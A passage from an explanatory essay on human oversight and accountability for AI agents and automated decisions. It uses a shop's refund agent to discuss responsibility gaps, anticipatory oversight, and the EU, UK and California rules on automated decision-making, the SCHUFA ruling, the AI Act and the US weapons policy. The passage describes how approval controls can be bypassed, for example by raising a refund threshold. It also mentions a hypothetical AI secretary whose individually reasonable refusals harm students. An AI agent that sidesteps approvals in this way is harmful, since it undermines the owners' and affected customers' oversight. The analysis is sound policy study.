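| The agent's confidence is low | Catching likely mistakes | Mistakes the agent is sure about | Someone who knows how reliable its confidence is |
| It doesn't match the user's request | Doing only what the user asked | Mistakes in the request itself | Someone who has tested the comparison |

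None of these rules is enough alone. The amount rule makes tracing easy, but somebody or something else has to respond to whether the refund is owed. For an £80 refund, only the agent does that, so the shop's control is no better than the agent's judgement. For the sofa, the manager could have done it too, given enough time and the order record. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which fits the shop better than a yes or no.

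Liu and Xu propose setting the level of human control according to risk. AI would decide routine matters alone, propose decisions under human supervision when risk is moderate, and only help a human decide when risk is high. They rightly add that the human's choice must affect the result. But this depends on the AI responding to the right reasons in low-risk cases, which nobody reviews.

Owners can also improve tracking by changing what the agent has to deal with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't safely handle cyclists. The shop could stop giving the agent refunds that follow an exchange, since it often gets those refunds wrong.

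An action can be wrong even when a person has meaningful control over it. The agent deducted the unlawful handling fee from the £80 kettle refund, as the owner's policy required. She may have had full control over that bad policy, in which case she should clearly answer for it.

Tracing can fail even when nobody intends to misuse the system. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will handle them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The shop would be in the same position if the supplier knew how often the agent mixed up orders and expected the manager to catch the mistakes, while the owner and manager accepted responsibility but believed the agent was almost never wrong.

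### Answering for the whole course of an agent's work

Some harm appears only across many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI secretary that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a clash with another appointment. But after a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, and she considers mentoring them an important part of her job. An assignment rule that considers each meeting separately might never alert her.

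The proposal, anticipatory oversight, requires the principal, the person the agent acts for, to set conditions for the agent's work in advance. These cover its purposes, its limits, the values it should consider and the situations in which it must ask her. She then inspects patterns in the agent's actions and revises the conditions. She still reviews individual actions when an agreed trigger occurs.

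Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must answer for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the particular event. They call this strict moral answerability. She owes an explanation, and the question of blame arises only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. People with a legitimate interest, such as the neglected students, can demand the explanation even if nobody can work out why the agent declined their meetings.

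The main objection is that people can answer only for harm they had a chance to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the research leader may have had no chance to stop a particular message, but she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. This reply depends on how broadly one describes the type, because almost any harm is foreseeable as "a mistake by the agent" and almost none is foreseeable in every detail. Baum and colleagues use the person's role to set the boundary. That works for the sofa example, because paying the right customer is plainly part of running a shop, but many roles are less clear.

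The supplier can be fully answerable as well. If the owner set sensible conditions and the software didn't follow them, the supplier has to explain why. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up, so the supplier's duty to explain doesn't reduce the owner's.

This partly fills the gap, because somebody always owes an explanation for harm within her role. But it doesn't identify anyone to blame when everyone acted reasonably, which is the case that makes Matthias's problem hard, and it doesn't settle the question of compensation. It also covers only a single human principal, such as the shop's owner. Extending it to a bank or government department would need further argument. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk that written conditions and regular inspections could become a show of control.

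### Who could have made the payment happen

Before deciding who ought to answer, it helps to know who had the power to cause or prevent the payment. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, divide control over an action into nine powers. Four of them are easy to confuse in the shop:

- Authorization determines whether a rule permits the refund.
- Approval confirms one particular request.
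- A policy decision applies the current rules to the facts at hand.
- A policy update changes the rules for later cases.

Approving a request doesn't show that the policy behind it is correct. When the manager approved the sofa refund, she confirmed that request but didn't choose the £1,000 threshold. If only the owner can change the threshold, the owner has to explain it. A veto can block a payment, but only if the payment goes through the route the veto covers.

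The framework assigns each power to a "trust domain", meaning everything under the same effective control. Two approvals count as one if the same administrator can issue both. Wu and colleagues then look for the smallest groups of domains that can cause an action, including through updates and recovery procedures. If the contractor still has an administrator's password and can raise the threshold to £10,000, he and the agent can get the sofa refund paid without the manager's approval, even though the normal procedure includes it.

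The paper models a security product from Havenlon, its authors' employer. In the model, an ordinary action requires five trust domains, but a route that involves replacing a certificate requires only three. The paper hasn't gone through peer review, and it leaves open whether anyone could bypass the controls in the deployed product.

Wu and colleagues don't assign moral responsibility. In their analysis, the holder of a power can be a computer service or even an attacker, so an organisation would still have to name a person for each power and give her the means to use it well. But on their analysis, the contractor can't excuse himself by saying that the manager had the final decision if the contractor could have removed the need for it. They also treat control over the evidence as a separate power. If the supplier writes the only log of what its agent did, the shop may have to rely on that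 log to decide whether the supplier was at fault.

### Gaps the rule creates and gaps it exposes

One way to test whether an assignment rule creates an accountability gap is to imagine the same agent with every refund going to a reviewer who has enough time, information and authority. If someone who can't answer for the result now could do so then, the rule at least partly created the gap.

A capable reviewer would understand each refund and know that she had to answer for it. This would close the gap in which the supplier relies on the manager and the manager relies on the agent. The rule helped create that gap by requiring an approval that everyone treated as a judgement of whether the refund was justified. The UK visa system carried a similar risk because an officer formally made every decision.

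Small refund decisions that nobody sees create a more practical gap in accountability. If the agent wrongly refuses an £80 claim and handles the complaint itself, the owner ought to answer for the mistake, but she may never hear about it. She could reduce this gap by sending all complaints to a person and checking a random sample of refusals.

Even an excellent reviewer might still be unable to explain why the agent confused two orders, and careful reviewing wouldn't make the supplier disclose its error rate. Lowering the £1,000 threshold wouldn't fix either problem, because the assignment rule only exposes them. The owner would need better records from the agent and a contract that gives her access to the supplier's test results.

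A sound argument about who should answer for a result doesn't determine who is held responsible. Green makes a good case that Detroit's police chief and the technology companies should answer for the wrongful arrest, but the detective and the commanding officer were the ones who faced discipline.

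## How laws and regulators treat the separation

Suppose the shop starts letting customers pay for pianos in instalments, and software decides who gets credit. A customer the software wrongly refuses may have a legal right to have a person review her case. In the EU, the UK and California, that right depends partly on whether a person already took part in the decision, so adding a reviewer to check the software's decisions can also remove that right. Other laws impose duties according to the kind of system, and some regulators have begun to describe how an organisation can tell whether its reviewers are effective. These texts set out what organisations have to do but don't show whether they comply.

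### Rights that depend on who decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

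If the shop's software refuses a customer credit and nobody looks at the application, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the manager properly reviews the application before refusing it, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the customer loses the special right to contest the refusal. She keeps her other GDPR rights, such as the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the manager's part in the decision "human involvement" and the review a customer can request after an automated decision "human intervention".

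Whether adding the manager helps customers depends on what share of mistakes she catches and how many wrongly refused customers would otherwise have complained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software would refuse 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If nobody reviews the refusals in advance, a fifth of those 50 ask for human intervention, and the person who responds corrects nine mistakes in ten, then nine applicants get the credit they should have had. If the manager reviews every refusal in advance and catches 40 per cent of the mistakes, 20 get it. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's coding testers did, about seven do, and the other 43 lose the right to a later review. Reviewing both before and after the decision would help more people, but Article 22 guarantees the later review only if there was no meaningful earlier one.

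Article 22 applies almost regardless of whether a decision was correct. It depends on how an organisation made the decision and how much the decision matters, so a customer whom the software correctly refused has the same rights as one it wrongly refused. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a fine against a company whose software deactivated accounts through which people earned money. The software did this when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no person assessed the cases. After complaints from 171 people, a European data protection authority treated this as prohibited automated decision-making and also found that the company hadn't been transparent enough. On that reasoning, the company needed a valid exception even for accounts whose owners had committed fraud. The decision was still open to appeal when the article appeared. The fine is probably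 the €825 million one against Uber that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links to Article 22.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which let organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. According to the government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, most of the Act's data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

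A decision is solely automated under the new articles if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. With Parliament's approval, a government minister can also make regulations that specify when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, so the legal meaning could change even if what reviewers do stays the same.

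The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out its reading of the test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point when she can still affect it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
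- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

She should do this for every decision. If the shop's manager checks a random 5 per cent of credit refusals, she can get a good estimate of the error rate, but the other 95 per cent are still solely automated. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. These criteria guard against quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps the software's decision, but a manager can meet all of them and still misread an applicant's income.

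The guidance also affects assignment rules, because the ICO distinguishes making a decision from applying a simple rule that a person has already set. When a business chooses which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects other cards makes no separate decision. The shop's £1,000 refund threshold looks similar, because the owner chose it and the software only compares two numbers. But the ICO also says that designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before the system produces a decision about a particular person. Both statements can be true if the rule is simple enough that its author settled each result in advance. A ban on one type of card meets that condition, but a credit rule with 40 weighted factors wouldn't, even if a person chose every weight.

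A rule that sorts people by evaluating them is more likely to count as a decision. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of hospital software that uses symptoms, medical history and demographic data to put patients into urgency categories. If the software determines their priority without meaningful human involvement, the ICO treats the triage as automated decision-making, even though medical staff will presumably treat the patients later. The triage rule can still be outcome-blind, because it estimates how urgent a case is, not whether the eventual treatment will be right. An outcome-blind rule can therefore be a significant decision about the people it sorts, so the ICO's distinction between simple rules and evaluations of people doesn't match the distinction between outcome-blind rules and rules that judge the merits.

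The shop's threshold has a different legal effect. It determines which refunds no person sees, though it may not be a decision itself. If the agent refuses an £80 claim by evaluating the customer's data, the refusal is solely automated, whatever the owner's reason for leaving small refunds to the agent. The safeguards then apply only if losing £80 would significantly affect the customer. For most people it wouldn't, but the ICO lists financial circumstances among the factors to consider. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone if it can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

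The guidance isn't law and wasn't final in late 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the ICO expected to finish it in the summer and follow it in 2027 with a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming.

Some evidence already suggests that practice falls short of the law. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects. Several didn't know or didn't acknowledge this, as Arnold & Porter note, so they are very unlikely to have offered rejected candidates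 the safeguards. The ICO didn't choose the employers to measure how common the problem is, but their confusion suggests that candidates will find it hard to use a right that depends on human involvement when the employer misjudges whether a person or a system made the decision.

### California's narrower definition

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it was used, and usually let them opt out. It can often avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these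 duties.

The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who considers only the software's recommendation, without reading other relevant information she has, wouldn't meet this definition.

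The same change, adding a qualified reviewer, has a different effect in each place:

| Law | Significant decision by software alone | Same decision with a properly involved person |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited, with three exceptions that require safeguards | Article 22 doesn't apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Mostly allowed, with four safeguards | The four safeguards aren't required |
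| California's rules | Allowed, with notice, an explanation on request and usually an opt-out or appeal | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |

An organisation in the EU has the strongest legal reason to add a human reviewer, because without one it may not be able to make the decision. In the UK and California, adding a reviewer mainly saves the cost of the safeguards that would otherwise apply. A business there could therefore be less willing to pay for a good reviewer if handling a few complaints is cheaper, but it would also have less reason to employ a token one.

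### When an earlier score is the decision

A reviewer can have full formal authority to depart from a score and still follow it almost every time. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

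The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

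The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. In the shop example, a customer refused credit because of an outside score could demand an explanation from the company that calculated it, even if the manager signed the refusal.

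Under the ruling, whether a score is a decision depends on what other people do with it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, and another investigates them and refuses 55 per cent. The scoring company sends both banks the same scores, but a score probably counts as a decision only for applicants to the first bank. This is awkward for the company, which might not know how its clients use the scores. Hsu and colleagues' tiers also depend on what other people do, since an agent's tier changes when its reviewers stop paying attention.

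The court set no threshold for how strong the reliance must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. Different findings could have led to a different result. The ruling determined which rules applied to OQ's score, not whether the score was accurate or whether she should have received the loan. A score can comply with all of those rules and still be wrong about a particular person.

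The UK's visa tool shows how much the missing threshold matters. Officers in Croydon granted nearly all green-rated visit applications but only about half of the red ones, so a lawyer could argue that the ratings mattered a great deal. But granting about half of the red applications falls well short of following the rating in almost all cases, which would make the SCHUFA reasoning much harder to apply.

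### Systems that choose which cases people see

Two years before the SCHUFA ruling, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analysed processes with both automated and human stages. Using stylised versions of real systems, they describe five complications for Article 22. One illustration is an employer whose software rejects 700 of 1,000 job applications and whose recruiter reads the other 300.

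- **Selective automation.** The recruiter takes her work seriously, so the process as a whole seems to involve a person. But she never sees 700 of the applicants.
- **Locating the decision.** For someone the recruiter rejects, the decision could be her rejection, the software's ranking or both.
- **Potential and actual effects.** The software could have rejected any of the 1,000. It is unclear whether its decision was significant for all of them or only for those who lost their chance of the job.
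- **Foreclosed outcomes.** The recruiter can choose freely among the 300, but an earlier automated step has removed everyone else.
- **Attention to the last step.** Lawyers who examine only the recruiter's choice may overlook the software that had more influence on the result.

The SCHUFA ruling partly settles which step counts as the decision. If a recruiter nearly always follows the software's ranking, the ranking can be the decision. The court also discouraged looking only at the last step, recognising that an organisation could otherwise avoid Article 22 by calling an automated stage preparation.

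The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle how the law treats selective automation. Every loan applicant in the case had a score, so the court didn't have to consider a process in which only some people reach a human. Article 22 is most naturally read as protecting each person separately, so the 700 rejected applicants can rely on it even if the recruiter reads every other application carefully. The ICO's position on spot checks supports the same reading in the UK. But this reading isn't explicit in Article 22 or the SCHUFA ruling, and an employer might argue that its process as a whole includes a person.

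The question about potential effects also remains open. The ICO advises organisations to apply safeguards to everyone if they can't separate the seriously affected people from the rest. That is a practical answer, but UK guidance doesn't bind EU courts. In the recruitment example, the employer can easily separate the 700, so it might offer safeguards only to them.

The SCHUFA reasoning is hardest to apply to systems that only change how closely a person looks at a case. Croydon's daily targets, for example, gave officers more time for red applications than for green ones. Suppose an officer looks more closely at an application because it is rated red, and finds a genuine reason to refuse it. She hasn't drawn strongly on the rating, because she would refuse an application for that reason whatever its rating. But the rating may still have changed the outcome, since an officer with less time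 for a green application might have missed the reason and granted the visa.

The Dutch benefits model had the same effect, and it also delayed payments. A court could probably address the delay more easily, because withholding money a family needs for rent may be a significant effect even if the family eventually gets it. The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" leaves room for that conclusion. It would be harder to argue that the model decided which families lost their benefits, because it only selected the files to which employees applied the strict rules. In such cases an assignment rule can have great influence, but the SCHUFA reasoning is of little help.

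A rule that assigns claims by amount raises a smaller version of the problem. The £1,000 threshold doesn't evaluate customers, but it gives a £1,050 claim a human reviewer and leaves a £950 claim with the agent. If the agent wrongly refuses both claims and the reviewer catches the mistake on the larger one, the threshold has affected who gets paid, though few people would call it a decision about either customer.

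### Classes that don't establish lawfulness

The EU's AI Act instead bases its main duties on what a system is for. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as medical devices, or are such products themselves. Others are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing or border control. As with Canada's impact levels, the classification applies to the whole system, whether or not a particular output is right.

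The shop's credit software would be high-risk under the Act if it uses AI to evaluate customers' creditworthiness. Its refund agent probably wouldn't be, even though it can send £5,000 to a stranger. The £1,000 threshold on its own isn't an AI system, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules people have defined. The Act therefore covers some systems that assign human control, but not the simple thresholds that many businesses use for the same purpose.

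Adding a person to the process doesn't usually change a system's risk class under the AI Act. National Law Review notes that a system supporting decisions about employees may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. An employer whose recruiter carefully reviews the software's rankings can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but the software still has to meet the AI Act's requirements.

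Article 6(3) does provide an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they don't materially influence decisions. It covers systems that do any of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
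- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers

The recitals give the example of software that sorts incoming documents into categories or finds duplicate applications. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, however small its part in the decision. If its use fell within Annex III, a model like the Dutch benefits office's would therefore be high-risk, even though it only selected cases for employees to check. The AI Act addresses Binns and Veale's concern more directly than the SCHUFA ruling does, because nobody has to prove how strongly the employees relied on the model. But the provider first assesses for itself whether the exemption applies, and must document that assessment. A provider that mistakes influential sorting for a narrow procedural task may leave its system outside the high-risk rules until a regulator notices.

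For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the organisation using the system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the circumstances, they must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the shop, the provider would have to supply a screen that lets the manager examine and change a credit decision, and the owner would have to give her the time and authority to do so.

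Article 14 also requires human checks on certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people with suitable competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The requirement applies whether or not the match is correct. Like AI models that share blind spots, two reviewers may be fooled by the same similar-looking faces, so the second may add little. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of false matches that reviewers must stop.

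Recital 63 states that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't mean its use is lawful under other EU or national law. The shop's credit software could meet every oversight requirement and still break the law by discriminating against some customers. The high-risk label isn't evidence of a violation either, because the Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements. Recitals explain how to read the law and don't create separate duties, but this one confirms that classifying a system is different from judging its merits.

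Most of these duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and high-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. In late 2026, regulators therefore couldn't yet enforce Article 14 or Article 26, and there was no record of how organisations comply with them.

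### Human judgment and legal review for weapons

The US Defense Department makes a similar separation in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it reissued in January 2023. The policy requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A commander can therefore exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

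Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The policy exempts some classes, such as certain weapons that operators supervise while defending a base or ship against sudden attacks. Under this assignment rule, the type of weapon and its use determine who must approve it. The rule doesn't require an estimate of whether a particular attack will be lawful.

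Lawyers must review the weapon's legality separately, and the people who authorise or use it must follow the law of war. The legal review considers whether the military can lawfully use the weapon at all, while a commander has to judge a particular attack. A commander can still order an unlawful attack with a weapon that has passed its legal review, has senior approval and allows appropriate human judgment. The policy keeps these steps separate, so approval at one step should not count as approval at the others. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, an outsider can't determine from the text how much judgment a commander exercised.

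### Checking whether oversight works

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addresses the quality of human review in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The TechDispatch lists assumptions that often turn out to be wrong, including that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that operators have the authority to disagree, and that explanations necessarily improve their oversight. It illustrates each with cases or studies. It isn't a legal interpretation, so ignoring its advice doesn't in itself break a rule.

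Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they could get. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but many had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the official procedure would have seen that advisers could override the software, but would have missed these obstacles.

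From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices but processed many without proper review, partly because management's targets rewarded the number they issued. The European Data Protection Supervisor concludes that reviewers need both the power to intervene and intentions that fit their role.

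A study of bias that the EDPS also cites suggests that it is hard to ensure good intentions by relying on individual reviewers. The European Commission's research centre ran hiring and lending experiments with 1,400 professionals, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that wasn't. The participants were no more likely to follow the fairer recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the shop's owner wants as many piano sales as possible, a manager may approve loans that customers can't afford, whatever the software recommends. Giving the manager more time for each application wouldn't remove that incentive.

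The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the ability to override the system in practice, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding automatically. The organisation would then be responsible for finding out how people use the system, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling a court needs evidence of how people use a score. The four conditions don't require the operator to catch a given share of errors, so an operator could satisfy all of them and still miss most errors because they are hard to see.

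The Dutch data protection authority (AP) gives organisations more detailed questions in its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covering the reviewer, the technology, the process and how the organisation manages it. For instance, the authority asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and how they can correct its data. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a person can see that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, software treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma.

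These examples show what a person can add, but a reviewer who has only the software's inputs could notice the comma and not the appointment, unless someone told her about it. According to the AP, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information is relevant. The manager who could only block the £60 kettle refund, and saw only the agent's summary, would have trouble meeting this standard. The AP also warns that more human discretion isn't always better, because reviewers may have biases that the software doesn't.

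The draft also warns that an organisation can become so absorbed in reviewers' workloads and screens that it overlooks whether the decision itself is unethical. This warning applies to every test of human involvement. In the draft's insurance example, a firm tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide too often in favour of policyholders. Better screens and more time might help the reviewers follow this instruction more accurately. To find the problem, somebody has to examine the purpose of the decisions as well as how people oversee them.

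Singapore's media and technology regulator applied similar ideas to AI agents in a voluntary framework published in January 2026. Besides the approval triggers described earlier, the framework recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. These audits are closer to measuring a catch rate than the AI Act's requirement of competent people, but organisations can choose how to carry them out. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would provide strong evidence that oversight works, but an organisation could instead count completed approvals, which would provide very little.

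The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025, and they cover AI agents. Financial firms would assess each use of AI by its potential impact, the complexity of the technology and how much they rely on it. A bank would apply stricter controls to an agent that approves loans on its own than to one that drafts letters for employees to check. If the bank wrongly believed that employees were checking the letters, it would underestimate how much it relies on the agent.

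The ICO invited evidence about agents on 8 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. The shop's owner could say she chose her £100 and £1,000 lines deliberately. But they depend only on money, and an agent can reveal a customer's address while paying a £3 refund, so she would need another rule for what the agent does with personal data.

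### What the four approaches leave open

| Approach | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rights that depend on human involvement | Avoiding safeguards with a token reviewer | A properly involved reviewer makes a mistake, and the person affected has fewer ways to contest it |
| Treating an earlier step as the decision | Hiding a decisive score behind a human signature | Software changes how closely people look at a case without dictating the result |
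| Duties that depend on a class | Escaping oversight duties by adding a final human decision | A system outside the listed uses causes serious harm, or reviewers of a listed system miss most errors |
| Testing whether oversight works | Assuming that a trained, authorised reviewer must be effective | An organisation ignores voluntary advice or chooses an easy test |

The approaches can reinforce one another. If the shop uses an outside credit score, the SCHUFA ruling may entitle a customer to an explanation from the scoring company. The AI Act will require the software to support human oversight even if the manager makes the final decision, and an audit could reveal that the manager misses most mistakes. But even a skilled manager who catches nine mistakes in ten could miss the one in this customer's application. The customer would then be refused the loan for her piano, even though every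 rule about human involvement may have worked as intended. To challenge the refusal itself, she needs a law about its substance, such as a ban on discrimination or a duty to correct inaccurate data, and even then she may have no legal right to the loan.
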